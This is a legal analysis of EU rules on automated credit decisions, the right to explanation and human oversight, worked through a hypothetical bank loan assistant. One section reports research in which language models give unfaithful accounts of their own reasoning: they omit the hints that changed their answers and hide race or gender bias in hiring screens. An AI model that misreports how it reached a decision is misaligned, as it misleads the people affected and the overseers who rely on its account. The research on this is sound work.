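A bank employee who confirms 200 refusals an hour is not making those decisions. If employees rarely depart from the score, that is weaker evidence that they aren't deciding, because a good model may be right most of the time. The bank has to prove that the human involvement is real, so it should record the reasons for individual decisions. Whether reviewers catch the machine's mistakes is a separate question from this legal test.

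How this test fits with the SCHUFA ruling is unclear when a bank calculates the score itself. A conscientious loan officer may study the whole file and still rely heavily on the score. The CJEU was concerned about a gap in protection between two companies, and no such gap exists when the bank both calculates the score and makes the decision. But the Austrian judgment suggests that courts may also apply the ruling within one organisation. A bank is safer if it gives its staff enough other information that the score does not determine the outcome.

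### The loan assistant's answer, suggestion and refusal

When the loan assistant explains what a fixed interest rate is or what the bank's general lending criteria are, it decides nothing about the customer. But if it tells a customer "You are not eligible" and closes the application form, it has refused them, even if the bank classifies the exchange as customer support.

A suggestion is usually outside Article 22 as well, because the customer can ignore it and apply for another loan. This changes if the assistant hides the cheaper loans from some customers who have no other way to apply for them. According to the EDPB's guidelines, personalised prices can also have a significant effect if they are so high that they effectively exclude someone.

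The refusal meets all three conditions, and recital 71 gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. The bank must therefore choose an exception before it launches the assistant. For small loans, it could rely on the contract exception and document why employees could not handle the applications in a comparable time. Explicit consent is safer if the bank can offer a real alternative.

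The Consumer Credit Directive, whose rules have applied since November, adds a wider right. When a creditworthiness assessment involves automated processing, the consumer can ask the lender for an explanation, give their own view and request a review of the decision. This right applies even if the processing is only partly automated, so a bank cannot avoid it by involving an employee in the decision. But the Directive covers only certain consumer credit, and member states implement it through national law, so the bank has to check the law of each country where it lends.

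### Advice that people follow without question

Article 22 of the GDPR seldom applies when a person decides for themselves how to act on a tool's output, even though the consequences may be far worse than those of a refused loan. For example, a man with chest pain might stay at home because a symptom checker gave heartburn as the probable cause.

The SCHUFA ruling is hard to extend to such cases, even if the man drew strongly on the app's result, as the banks did on the score. The ruling concerns a score sent to a third party, which Article 4(10) of the GDPR defines as someone other than the data subject, and here the man was the data subject. The CJEU's broad reading of "decision" gives some support for extending the ruling, but the Court was dealing with people whom an institution had refused something. Treating people as subject to a decision whenever they trust advice would go considerably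 further.

A tool's output counts as a decision if it controls what happens next. If a health insurer pays for a specialist only when its app recommends one, the recommendation is a decision about access to care. A benefits checker makes a decision if it blocks people from submitting a claim, but not if it displays "You probably do not qualify" above a working link to the form. For a claimant who gives up after reading that message, though, the effect is much the same as being blocked.

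One reason for drawing the line here is that a right to human intervention makes sense against a bank, which can reverse its refusal, but the company behind the symptom checker has no decision to reverse. People who use the checker need accurate advice, and they may need compensation if bad advice harms them. Accuracy is covered mainly by medical-device law and the AI Act's duties for providers, and compensation is covered mainly by liability law. The GDPR still requires the company to process users' data fairly, but it does not give them a right to have a doctor check the result.

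### The proposal to rewrite Article 22

The Commission's GDPR Omnibus proposal would replace the right not to be subject to automated decisions with a list of conditions under which companies may make them. It would also loosen the contract exception so that it applies even if a human could have made the decision.

The proposed recital 38 presents this as a matter of legal certainty. Under the recital, as reproduced in the Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), controllers should also use the less intrusive option when several automated methods work equally well. The comparison covers only automated methods, so it would never require a bank to use an employee instead.

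*The Digital Omnibus*, by the digital rights network EDRi, calls Article 22 one of the GDPR's key safeguards and says the proposal would weaken it. EDRi's main concern is that companies could justify automated decisions more easily in contractual settings. The objection is serious because loans, insurance, jobs and tenancies all involve contracts, so the exception for contracts could cover most of the decisions that matter to people.

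The Commission is right that a very strict reading of "necessary" would leave the contract exception with hardly any use, because a human could in principle make almost any decision that a machine makes. The EDPB's reading is less strict, as its example of the employer shows. Legislators could write that approach into the law by asking whether a human decision would be practicable. This would give companies more certainty while keeping it relevant whether a human could make the decision.

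The member states first seemed to side with the critics when the Council presidency's compromise text of 20 February 2026 deleted both the new Article 22 and recital 38. EDRi welcomed the deletion and urged negotiators not to reopen the article. But a revised text of 22 June, the Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), contains both provisions again in a different form. It appears to restore the wording about a right not to be subject to automated decisions, while keeping the Commission's looser contract exception. If so, the Council has kept the part of the proposal that EDRi considered most harmful. Under the same text, controllers that make automated decisions could not use the planned exemption from the privacy notice.

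The June text was a draft, so the wording may have changed again before the member states agreed on their mandate in October. White's summary of the mandate does not mention automated decisions. The Council's exact position on Article 22 is in the mandate itself, document ST 14756/2026, and accounts of the February deletion are out of date.

Parliament's industry and civil liberties committees published a joint draft report on 25 June. It largely keeps the safeguards on automated decisions from an earlier civil liberties draft, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). The joint draft may change before Parliament adopts its position. For now, a bank that relies on the contract exception has to show why its automated decisions are necessary.

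## What an explanation must contain

Under the GDPR, a controller that makes automated decisions must give people "meaningful information about the logic involved" and tell them what the processing may mean for them. Articles 13(2)(f) and 14(2)(g) require this information in the privacy notice, which normally comes before any decision. Article 15(1)(h) lets people ask for it later, so an applicant who wants to know why the loan assistant refused them can request it then. The controller must answer free of charge, normally within a month.

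The word "explanation" appears only in recital 71, not in any of these articles. Under that recital, people should be able "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached". Because recitals create no obligations, scholars argued for years about whether a right to explanation existed.

### The dispute over the GDPR's wording

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi argued in 2017 that the GDPR gave people a right to a general explanation of how a system works, but not to an explanation of a particular decision. A privacy notice can only give the general explanation, because it is written before any decision is made. Article 15 repeats the wording of the articles on privacy notices, so in their view it required nothing more. They also noted that Parliament had wanted to include an explanation among the binding safeguards, but the final text mentions it only in a recital. On this reading, a bank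 could send every refused applicant the same general description of its system.

Selbst and Powles replied in the same year that information is only meaningful if it means something to the person who receives it, who usually has no technical training. They argued that it should help people use their other rights, such as the right to contest a decision. They also doubted the distinction between explaining a system and explaining its decision, because someone who knows exactly how the system works and what data went into it can work out why it reached its result. Malgieri and Comandé reached a similar conclusion by reading the GDPR's articles together, finding a right to "legibility", which means that people should be able to understand for themselves how an algorithm used their data.

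Article 22(3) of the GDPR lets people contest an automated decision, but an applicant who has no idea what the decision was based on can hardly do so effectively. This supports a right to an explanation, even though the drafting history was a good argument against one.

Many scholars expected little from a right to an explanation, even if it existed. One reason, according to *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025), is that the GDPR's rules on automated decisions cover only those based solely on automated processing. The paper adds that an earlier EU rule on such decisions had gone largely unused.

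### The €10 phone contract

The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) settled the main question. An Austrian phone company had refused a contract to a woman known as CK because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found that she could not afford €10 a month. The data protection authority ordered the agency to explain the assessment. The agency challenged the order in court, arguing that trade secrets meant it did not have to say more, and lost in October 2019. It had told CK nothing about its method except that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting".

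The agency still provided nothing more, and Vienna's city council, which had to enforce the judgment, decided that the agency had done enough. CK sued again. The Vienna Administrative Court appointed an expert, who thought CK should receive her data, the formula, the value the agency had given her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. To let her check this information, the agency would also have to list the scores it had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after hers. The court had reason to want a check, since the information CK had received showed a very good credit standing, yet the agency's actual assessment had lost her the contract.

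The CJEU held that Article 15(1)(h) provides "a genuine right to an explanation", which covers both how the system works and the result it reached. The controller must explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data. The Court based this mainly on Article 22(3), because people who do not understand the reasons for a decision cannot contest it effectively. It also compared translations of the GDPR. The information is described as "useful" in the Dutch version and "relevant" in the Romanian, while the English and German words can also mean that it is easy to understand. The Court treated these meanings as complementary.

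Sending someone a complex formula or algorithm is not enough, and neither is a detailed description of every step, which would be too long and hard to follow. The Court also rejected the excuse that a system is too complicated to explain. A bank that cannot work out why its model refused someone is in breach of Article 15(1)(h), even if the model is accurate.

The Court did not adopt the expert's list. It suggested that the Austrian court might accept an explanation of how far different data would have changed the result. CK could check the data through the general right of access, which includes the credit profile the agency had generated about her. The agency also had to explain how the actual assessment differed from the favourable one it had shown her.

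It is less clear how much detail the Court requires about each factor. The judgment requires that people understand which of their data the controller used. The CJEU's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds "and how they have been used", but it does not bind the Court. The addition fits the duty to explain the principles applied, so listing only the factors would be risky.

Twelve days after the judgment, Austria's data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), sent a circular to the trade association for financial service providers, warning that a general description of a scoring method would probably not be enough. The explanation has to address the individual's own case, and companies that do not give such an explanation may be fined.

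### A refusal worked through

Suppose the loan assistant scores applications with this formula and accepts those that reach 400 points:

Score = 300 + 0.1 × monthly income − 0.4 × monthly debt payments + 10 × years in current job

An applicant earns €1,900 a month, pays €350 a month towards debts and has been in the same job for three years. The score is 300 + 190 − 140 + 30 = 380, so the assistant refuses the application.

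| Factor | Applicant's figure | Points | Figure that would have given 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting points | – | 300 | – |
| Monthly income | €1,900 | +190 | €2,100 |
| Monthly debt payments | €350 | −140 | €300 |
| Years in current job | 3 | +30 | 5 |

The last column contains three counterfactual explanations, which describe how the facts would have had to differ for the result to change. Each one changes only one of the three figures. Wachter and Mittelstadt proposed this method with Chris Russell soon after arguing that there was no right to explanation. The bank can find counterfactuals by changing the inputs and running the model again, even if the model is far too complex to write on one line.

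A poor reply to the applicant might read:

> "Our system assesses applications using recognised statistical methods and a range of factors, including your financial situation. Unfortunately, your score did not meet our requirements. We cannot give further details because our scoring method is a trade secret."

The bank could send the same reply to any applicant. It leaves out which data the bank used and what would have changed the result, and the bank treats trade secrecy as a reason to give no explanation.

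An adequate reply needs only a little more space:

> "Our system refused your application automatically. It used your income of €1,900 a month and your three years in your current job, both from your application form. It also used your debt payments of €350 a month, from your credit report. Higher income and more years in a job raise the score, and higher debt payments lower it. You scored 380 points and needed 400. You would have reached 400 with debt payments of €300 a month, an income of €2,100 a month or five years in your job, if the other two facts had stayed the same. Our criteria may change, so we can't promise that the same figures would be enough in a future application. If a figure is wrong, or if there is something else we should consider, you can reply to this message, and an employee who can change the decision will review it."

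This reply lets the applicant check for mistakes they might otherwise never find. If they finished paying off a €50-a-month loan in the spring and the credit report still includes it, the correct score is 400 and the bank should have accepted the application. The applicant can then have the record corrected and contest the refusal.

### Why a true explanation can still mislead

Applicants can usually reach the threshold in more than one way, and the bank chooses which ones to mention. This applicant would also have reached 400 with €100 more income and one more year in the job. The smallest single change is the €50 cut in debt payments if measured in euros, but the rise in income if measured as a percentage (about 11%, compared with 14% for the debts). A helpful reply includes changes the applicant can realistically make. Telling a 60-year-old that they would have got the loan at 40 may be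 accurate, but it doesn't help them get one. It could, however, be useful evidence of age discrimination.

Another common method compares the applicant with an average one. Suppose the average applicant earns €2,500, pays €300 towards debts and has been in the job for six years. This applicant would score 490 points, 110 more than the refused applicant. Income accounts for 60 points of the gap, time in the job for 30 and debts for 20. By this method, debts are the least important of the three reasons, yet a €50 cut in debt payments would have been enough to get the loan. Both accounts are correct because they use different comparisons, and a bank should tell the applicant which one it is using.

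Counterfactuals can also conceal a factor. Suppose the formula starts at 320 points and deducts 20 for people who live in certain postcodes. An applicant who lives in one of them and has the same finances as before still scores 380, and all three counterfactuals in the table remain true. But the same person living elsewhere would have scored 400 and received the loan. If the bank mentions only income, debts and employment, its answer is true but hides what may be the most objectionable part of the decision. The CJEU's requirement that people understand which of their data the controller used would rule this out. Counterfactuals should therefore accompany a full list of the factors, not replace it.

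Even a complete explanation does not show that the bank was right to use a factor. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) argues that methods for generating explanations are inadequate for credit scoring, and calls for "justifiable AI" and a broad reading of the term "explanation". The postcode example supports part of this argument, because an applicant may understand that their address lowered their score by 20 points and still want to know why it should count. The judgment does not clearly require the bank to answer that in its explanation, though the bank may have to defend the factor if the applicant complains of discrimination.

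### How courts weigh trade secrets

Dun & Bradstreet had relied on trade secrets, and Austrian law generally denied people access to their data if this would reveal a business secret. The CJEU held that the GDPR does not allow such a rule because it requires the interests to be weighed in each case. Under recital 63, trade secrets can limit what a company discloses, but the company should not refuse to provide any information at all.

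A company that wants to withhold information can no longer make that decision alone. It must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), a commentary on the judgment, notes that consumers still have no right to obtain the weighting of their data directly. It describes disclosure to an authority as a first step.

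The law firm Arthur Cox (2025) suggests that companies prepare a simple explanation in advance to reduce the risk of having to reveal secrets. This is sensible advice, but even a simple explanation can reveal the whole formula. From the adequate reply above, the applicant learns that they were 20 points short and that €50 less in debt payments would have closed the gap. Anyone who assumes a simple formula can work out that each euro of debt payments lowers the score by 0.4 points. The same arithmetic gives 0.1 points for each euro of income and 10 for each year in the job, and the starting figure of 300 follows from the total.

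The bank could omit the score and the threshold but keep the three counterfactuals. The applicant would then learn how much the factors matter relative to one another, but not how many points each is worth. This might be a reasonable compromise if the bank can show that the exact weights deserve protection. With a more complex model, revealing the weights is less of a concern because a few counterfactuals reveal little about how the model treats other applicants.

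Lenders also worry that people will use explanations to manipulate the result. Someone could spread a debt over more years to bring the monthly payments down to €300 and pass the credit check, while owing more interest in total. This is mainly a weakness of the formula. Secrecy is easier to defend for fraud checks than for facts the bank can verify, such as income, because explaining a fraud check could show criminals which warning signs to avoid.

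### Article 86 of the AI Act and the Consumer Credit Directive

The AI Act has its own right to explanation in Article 86. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86* reproduces the version in force since July 2026. For consumer loans, Article 18 of the new Consumer Credit Directive provides a third such right. The three rights overlap, but each covers a different set of decisions.

| | GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | AI Act, Article 86 | Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18 |
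|---|---|---|---|
| Who may ask | The person whose data the controller used | A person subject to the decision who considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights | A consumer applying for credit |
| Of whom | The controller, which may be a credit agency | The deployer | The lender |
| About what | Automated decisions | Decisions with legal or similarly significant effects that the deployer takes on the basis of output from a high-risk system in Annex III | Creditworthiness assessments that involve automated processing of personal data |
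| What the answer covers | The procedure and principles actually applied, and the likely consequences | The AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision | The assessment, the logic and risks of the automated processing, and its effect on the decision |
| Exceptions | Trade secrets and other people's data can limit the answer; so can some laws | Critical infrastructure; limits in EU or national law; cases where other EU law already provides the right | Credit outside the Directive, such as most mortgages |
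| Usable in December 2026? | Yes | Probably not | Yes, through national law |

Article 86 matters most when a person makes the final decision. If a loan officer considers the whole file and also relies on a high-risk score, the refusal may not be an automated decision under the GDPR. Article 86 can still apply, because it does not require the decision to be solely automated. The bank would have to explain what the score contributed and what else led to the refusal, including the loan officer's reasons. The Consumer Credit Directive provides much of the same protection for consumer loans and adds human intervention and a review, which Article 86 does not provide.

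Article 86 does not cover systems that are high-risk only because they are medical devices. It also gives no right to an explanation to someone who uses a symptom checker at home, because no deployer makes a decision.

Under Article 86(3), the right applies only to the extent that other EU law does not already provide it. The European consumer organisation BEUC, in *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), reads this to mean that Article 86 will not apply where the GDPR's right to explanation does. The words "to the extent" may allow both to apply. If the GDPR gives a right to an explanation of how a score came about but not of what an official then did with it, Article 86 could cover what the official did. A contribution published by the research programme AlgoSoc argues that Article 86 may have limited practical impact, partly because the GDPR's right overshadows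 it. That seems likely for fully automated refusals, but not for decisions in which an employee takes part.

*Enlightenment 4.0* (Hospes, Müller and colleagues, 2025), a report for Austria's consumer protection ministry, points out that Article 86 gives companies no detailed instructions on what to disclose. The article also sets no deadline for an answer. A first request for the CJEU to interpret it dates from November 2024, long before it could apply, and came in a case involving the company Yettel Bulgaria.

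BEUC wants guidelines to fill these gaps. It would like deployers to explain decisions without being asked and, if they think they owe no explanation, to say why quickly. It also wants explanations detailed enough for people to spot breaches of the AI Act, such as biased data or a lack of human oversight. This last demand goes further than the Act, which mentions only the system's role and the main elements of the decision. A refused applicant could hardly judge the quality of a bank's training data from a letter, and a regulator with access to the technical documentation is better placed to do so.

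### Whether anyone can use Article 86 yet

Article 86 of the Act still seems, formally, to take effect on 2 August 2026, the date given in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86*, part of an unofficial online guide. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the AI Omnibus, postponed only the first three sections of Chapter III, and Article 86 is in Chapter IX.

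But Article 86 applies only to high-risk systems, and Article 6, which defines them, is in one of the postponed sections. In a presentation on the proposed postponement, the Council of the EU concluded that no system counts as high-risk until Article 6 applies, even though duties elsewhere in the Act, such as those in Article 86, may already apply. The final law kept this structure. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) also dates the practical effect of Article 86 from 2 December 2027, when the rules for Annex III systems begin to apply.

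An applicant whom a bank refuses in December 2026 probably cannot rely on Article 86, even though it refers to systems "listed in Annex III" and that list already exists. The list only describes uses of AI, while Article 6 makes those uses high-risk and exempts some of them. The applicant should therefore ask for an explanation under the GDPR and, for a consumer loan, under the national law that implements the Consumer Credit Directive.

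Even after December 2027, the exemption for older high-risk systems may limit the right to an explanation. Article 111(2) exempts their operators from "this Regulation", so a bank could argue that the exemption covers the whole Act, including Article 86, and that it need not explain decisions based on an old scoring system. The bank has the better argument on the wording, but an applicant could reply that the grace period exists mainly to give providers time to adapt their products, as recital 39 of the AI Omnibus suggests, and that explaining a decision requires no redesign.

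### When a language model explains itself

A customer may ask the loan assistant, "Why did you refuse me?" Its language model will answer fluently whether or not it has access to the reason. If the scoring formula made the decision and the model has only the text of the conversation, its answer is a guess.

The CJEU requires an explanation of the procedure *actually* applied. Research on the faithfulness of model explanations gives reason for caution about a language model's explanation, even if the model assessed the application itself. An explanation is faithful if it matches what produced the output, but an unfaithful explanation can still be plausible.

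In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how one of the company's models, Claude 3.5 Haiku, added 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the sum while another calculated its last digit. When the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, its answer instead described carrying the one, the method taught in schools.

In another Anthropic study from 2025, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen and colleagues added hints to multiple-choice questions and examined the cases in which a hint changed a model's answer. The reasoning that Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote before answering mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek R1's did in 39%. In the rest, a reader would have seen an argument for the answer but no mention of the hint that had prompted it.

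The same problem can hide discrimination. Karvonen and Marks (2025) had language models screen job applicants and added realistic details to the instructions, such as a description of the company's culture. The models then recommended applicants for interview at rates that differed by up to 12% depending on the race or gender the application suggested, but their written reasoning showed no sign of this. An applicant given that reasoning as an explanation would have seen no reason to complain.

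Language models are also poor at producing counterfactuals about their own decisions. Mayne and colleagues (2025) asked models to change the facts of a case just enough to reverse their own prediction. The models usually changed too little, so the prediction stayed the same. When the researchers did not ask for the smallest change, the models usually reversed the prediction but changed far more than necessary. In the loan example, the first error would be like telling the applicant that debts of €340 would have been enough, and the second would be like telling them that they needed an income of €4,000.

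*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), a more recent paper by Mayne and other colleagues, is more favourable. It found, across 18 models, that a model's explanation of one answer helped observers predict its answers to related questions, and helped more than an explanation written by a different model. This suggests that models have some useful knowledge of how they decide. But 5% to 15% of the explanations, depending on the model, were seriously misleading.

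Explanations that are usually right could help a developer find faults in a model. They are much less suitable as legal answers, because each applicant is entitled to a true account of their own case and cannot tell whether the one they received is misleading. Human loan officers also give reasons they made up afterwards, sometimes without realising it. This is a reason to check their explanations too, but it does not make a model's explanations more accurate.

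The bank can still use a language model to write the reply. It should take the facts, the score and the counterfactuals from the record of the decision, have the model put them into plain language, and check automatically that the figures in the letter match the record. If a language model made the decision, the bank can find out which facts mattered by changing one at a time and rerunning the assessment, instead of asking the model. It should repeat each run, because a language model may give different answers to the same question. If the same application passes on some runs and fails on others, the bank should explain that chance played a part, and it should not use the system to refuse loans.

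### The Hamburg fine and the proposed limits on requests

The authority in Hamburg fined a company €492,000 over unexplained credit-card refusals, an amount it had reduced because the company cooperated and improved its procedures. A company can prevent this kind of failure by saving the inputs, model version and result for each decision. Without those records, it may be unable to reconstruct a refusal a few months later.

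The Commission's GDPR Omnibus proposal would make it easier for companies to refuse data access requests, including requests for an explanation. Article 12(5) already lets them refuse manifestly unfounded or excessive requests, or charge a fee for them, but they have to prove that a request qualifies. People do not have to give a reason for asking. In 2023, the CJEU held that a patient was entitled to a free first copy of their dental records even though they wanted it for a possible claim against the dentist.

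Under the Commission's proposal, companies could also refuse requests or charge for them when people abuse their rights "for purposes other than the protection of their data". Companies could also show more easily that a request was excessive, because reasonable grounds for believing so would be enough. The Commission wants to stop people from making requests only to put pressure on a company or to provoke a mistake and then claim compensation. Such requests do happen, and answering them takes time.

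An applicant who wants to contest an automated refusal should be unaffected by the change, because the GDPR provides the right to contest it. The position is less certain for someone who suspects discrimination and wants evidence for a claim under equality law, because a bank might call that a purpose other than data protection. Applicants may not know which kind of claim they have until they have read the explanation, so a test based on their purpose would be hard to apply fairly. If the change narrowed the GDPR right, Article 86 could fill part of the gap for high-risk systems from December 2027, because it applies to the extent that other EU law does not provide the same right.

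## Human oversight in law and in practice

An applicant who finds a mistake in a bank's explanation of a refusal needs someone there who can change the decision. The GDPR gives people a right to human intervention when a decision is fully automated. The AI Act requires providers to build high-risk systems that people can oversee, and deployers to appoint people to oversee them. A company may have to comply with all three rules for the same tool.

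| | Provider's design duty | Deployer's staffing duty | Right to human intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Articles 13 and 14 AI Act | Article 26 AI Act | Article 22(3) GDPR |
| Covers | High-risk systems | High-risk systems | Automated decisions based on contract or explicit consent, with or without AI |
| Requires | A system that people can understand, override and stop, with instructions | Competent, trained overseers with authority and support | A person who reconsiders the decision when asked |
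| Applies from | 2 December 2027 (Annex III) or 2 August 2028 (Annex I) | The same dates | 25 May 2018 |

### What the provider must build

The European Commission's *Article 14* reproduces the current text of the design duty. The provider must enable the people who oversee a high-risk system to do five things. For the loan assistant, they might look like this:

- understand what the system can and cannot do and notice when it misbehaves, for instance through an alert when refusals suddenly double;
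- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output;
- interpret the output correctly, which requires knowing what a score of 380 means and how uncertain it is;
- disregard or reverse the output, for instance by approving an application that the system wants to refuse;
- stop the system safely, so that waiting applications go to employees and do not disappear.

The provider can build human oversight measures into the system, tell the deployer to put them in place, or do both. The measures must suit the risks, the context and how independently the system works. The Act sets a fixed number of reviewers only for remote biometric identification. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for policing and border control.

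Article 14 doesn't require a person to check every decision. As *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) puts it, a human must be able to override the system but need not be present. The loan assistant could therefore refuse applications automatically and still comply with Article 14, although the bank would need an exception under Article 22 GDPR.

The provider must also supply instructions for use. According to the European Commission's *Article 13*, these must cover the system's accuracy, the circumstances that could reduce it, the oversight measures and, where relevant, how to interpret the output and collect the logs. When appropriate, they must also give the system's performance for particular groups. If the assistant is less accurate for self-employed applicants, the loan officers need to know so that they can read those files most carefully.

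### Whom the deployer must appoint

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires overseers to have competence, training, authority and support. A loan officer, for example, would need to understand lending and the system's typical mistakes, be allowed to depart from its proposals, and have enough time to read the file. The deployer can otherwise organise the work as it likes.

Companies tend to point to an organisational chart and assume that it is enough to show human oversight, according to the IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*. A chart shows who is responsible, but not whether that person has been trained or has ever overturned a decision.

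People can easily overlook whether the experts involved in oversight have the authority to change how a system is used. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises the EU's own institutions, gives an example in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). In 2020 England's exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to change how the regulator applied the algorithm.

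The deployer must also monitor the system. If it has reason to think the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights even when used as instructed, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities. Banks satisfy the monitoring duty by following the internal governance rules in financial services law, but they must still appoint competent overseers.

It is still hard to say what would satisfy a regulator. The Commission published draft guidelines on classification in May 2026 but had not yet published its guidelines on the duties for high-risk systems, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission consults on draft guidelines clarifying classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). A European standard on transparency and human oversight was also at an early stage in March, when Serbia's standards institute (ISS) listed it as a newly approved project in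 *prSRPS EN 18229-3:2026* (2026).

### What a person can ask for under the GDPR

The right to human intervention belongs to the person affected, and it applies after the decision. For example, an applicant whose credit report still includes a repaid loan can send proof of the repayment and ask for an employee to review the case. The bank must then reconsider the application properly, though it does not have to grant the loan.

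The reviewer needs the power to change the result, as under the legal test for nominal involvement, so a call centre that can only read the refusal aloud does not provide human intervention. The reviewer must also consider what the applicant adds, such as a better-paid job starting next month that the score could not include. In July 2025, the Dutch data protection authority published guidance that requires reviewers to consider all relevant factors, including those the algorithm did not use, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*.

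*Doctrine as a Fixed Point* argues that, until late 2027, only contracts can determine whether a human fallback is real. This is too pessimistic for automated loan refusals, where the GDPR already requires a real human fallback. The claim is more accurate for tools that only advise, since Article 22 of the GDPR rarely covers them.

### Tools outside the high-risk class

The AI Act does not require human oversight of the legal-advice chatbot or of the part of the loan assistant that answers general questions. Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* notes that the softened duty to support AI literacy covers all AI systems. The bank must therefore still help the staff who run the chat to understand it.

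The GDPR right to human intervention depends on the decision, not on the system's risk class under the AI Act, so even a lender that uses a fixed formula may have to offer it.

A symptom checker used at home has no deployer to appoint an overseer, so much depends on whether the tool detects cases it cannot handle. The EDPS warns against assuming that it will, citing, among other examples, Babylon Health's symptom checker, which patients of Britain's National Health Service used. A BBC investigation in 2020 found that the chatbot could not consistently identify critical symptoms. The EDPS recommends that systems pass difficult cases to a person. For instance, a benefits system should alert an official when a claimant's income records conflict with their declared income.

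### Reviewing every decision, contested decisions or a sample

A bank can have employees check each proposed decision before it takes effect, review decisions that applicants contest, or check a random sample afterwards. The costs in the table are based on 1,000 applications and ten minutes per file.

| | Before each decision | On request | Random sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff time | About 167 hours | About 3 hours if 20 people ask | About 17 hours for a 10% sample |
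| Who benefits | Every applicant, if the reviewer notices the error | Applicants who ask | Mostly future applicants |
| Main weakness | Reviewers may start to approve whatever the system proposes | Many people never ask, and few contest a loan they should not have received | Most individual errors stay in place |

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* uses the field's usual terms for three forms of human oversight. A human "in the loop" approves each decision, one "on the loop" monitors the system and steps in when something looks wrong, and one "over the loop" sets objectives and reviews overall performance.

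Only human review of each decision, not monitoring alone, can take a decision outside Article 22 GDPR, and the review must be real. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) nevertheless argues that well-run monitoring under Article 14 of the AI Act may protect people better than a human who merely takes part in each decision, because the Act requires oversight to be effective.

The argument is convincing for errors that form a pattern. A loan officer who reads one self-employed applicant's file cannot see that the model undervalues self-employed people in general, but an analyst who compares 100 files might. But monitoring does little for an applicant the bank has already refused, unless the bank reopens the case. A bank using the loan assistant could sensibly send borderline applications to an employee, sample the rest and review any decision an applicant contests.

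For decisions with serious consequences, the EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) suggests that more than one person should check each decision independently. This at least doubles the cost of review. The checklist is a voluntary self-assessment tool for EU institutions, but most of it would work equally well in a bank. The checklist also suggests limiting reviewers' workload per shift and giving them authority to pause the whole system without fear of reprisal.

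### Whether reviewers catch errors

Much of the evidence concerns automation bias, which can lead people to miss a problem because the system did not flag it, or to follow wrong advice despite warning signs. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the size of the effect seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result.

In a 2023 study in the journal *Radiology*, which the EDPS cites, 27 radiologists assessed 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. The most experienced radiologists rated about 82% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestions were right, but only about 46% when they were wrong. For the least experienced, the share fell from about 80% to 20%. Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists made many errors that they would probably have avoided without the suggestions.

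*Doctrine as a Fixed Point* cites a randomised study by Wang and colleagues in which 40 clinicians looked for torn knee ligaments on MRI scans. Automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI assistance. Because this figure is a share of errors, it does not mean that the clinicians performed worse with the AI than without it.

Article 26 of the AI Act requires training for the people who oversee AI systems, but wrong AI advice can still mislead trained people. In a 2025 trial by Qazi and colleagues, 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of AI training diagnosed six written cases with help from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the researchers put errors into the advice on three of the cases. Those doctors scored 73% on average, against 85% for the others. The training may have reduced the effect of the errors, but the trial had no untrained group for comparison.

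Recruitment experiments are closer to the decisions that banks and public authorities make. Wilson and colleagues (2025) had 528 people choose between job applicants with help from a simulated AI. Without the AI, or with a neutral one, participants chose applicants of different races at equal rates. When the AI favoured one race, participants chose applicants of that race in up to 90% of cases.

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran a larger experiment with professionals and got a more complicated result, reported in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024). The researchers first had 528 people in Italy and Germany do timed sums and play a game in which they could repay or keep borrowed money. The researchers used the results to train a "generic" AI, which took gender and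 nationality into account, and a "fair" AI, which did not.

The researchers then asked 1,411 human resources and banking professionals to choose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. A third worked alone, a third had the fair AI and a third had the generic one. The professionals earned more if the people they chose did well at the sums or repaid more money. Those with an AI saw its grade for each applicant and the reasons for it, and the researchers told them whether the AI took gender and nationality into account.

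Participants followed the generic AI as often as the fair one, despite that warning. Those who worked alone slightly favoured women, but those who used the fair AI did not. The generic AI led participants to discriminate against women and Italians. The fair AI did not remove nationality bias, partly because participants overrode it to suit their own preferences.

But they did not follow either AI's advice closely. Even when the AI graded one applicant clearly higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, although most of them would have earned more by always following the advice. Gaudeul and colleagues describe this as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to rely on a machine, rather than automation bias. So people can reject much of a system's advice and still adopt its biases. A bank could not prove that its loan officers are an effective check just by showing that they often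 disagree with the score.

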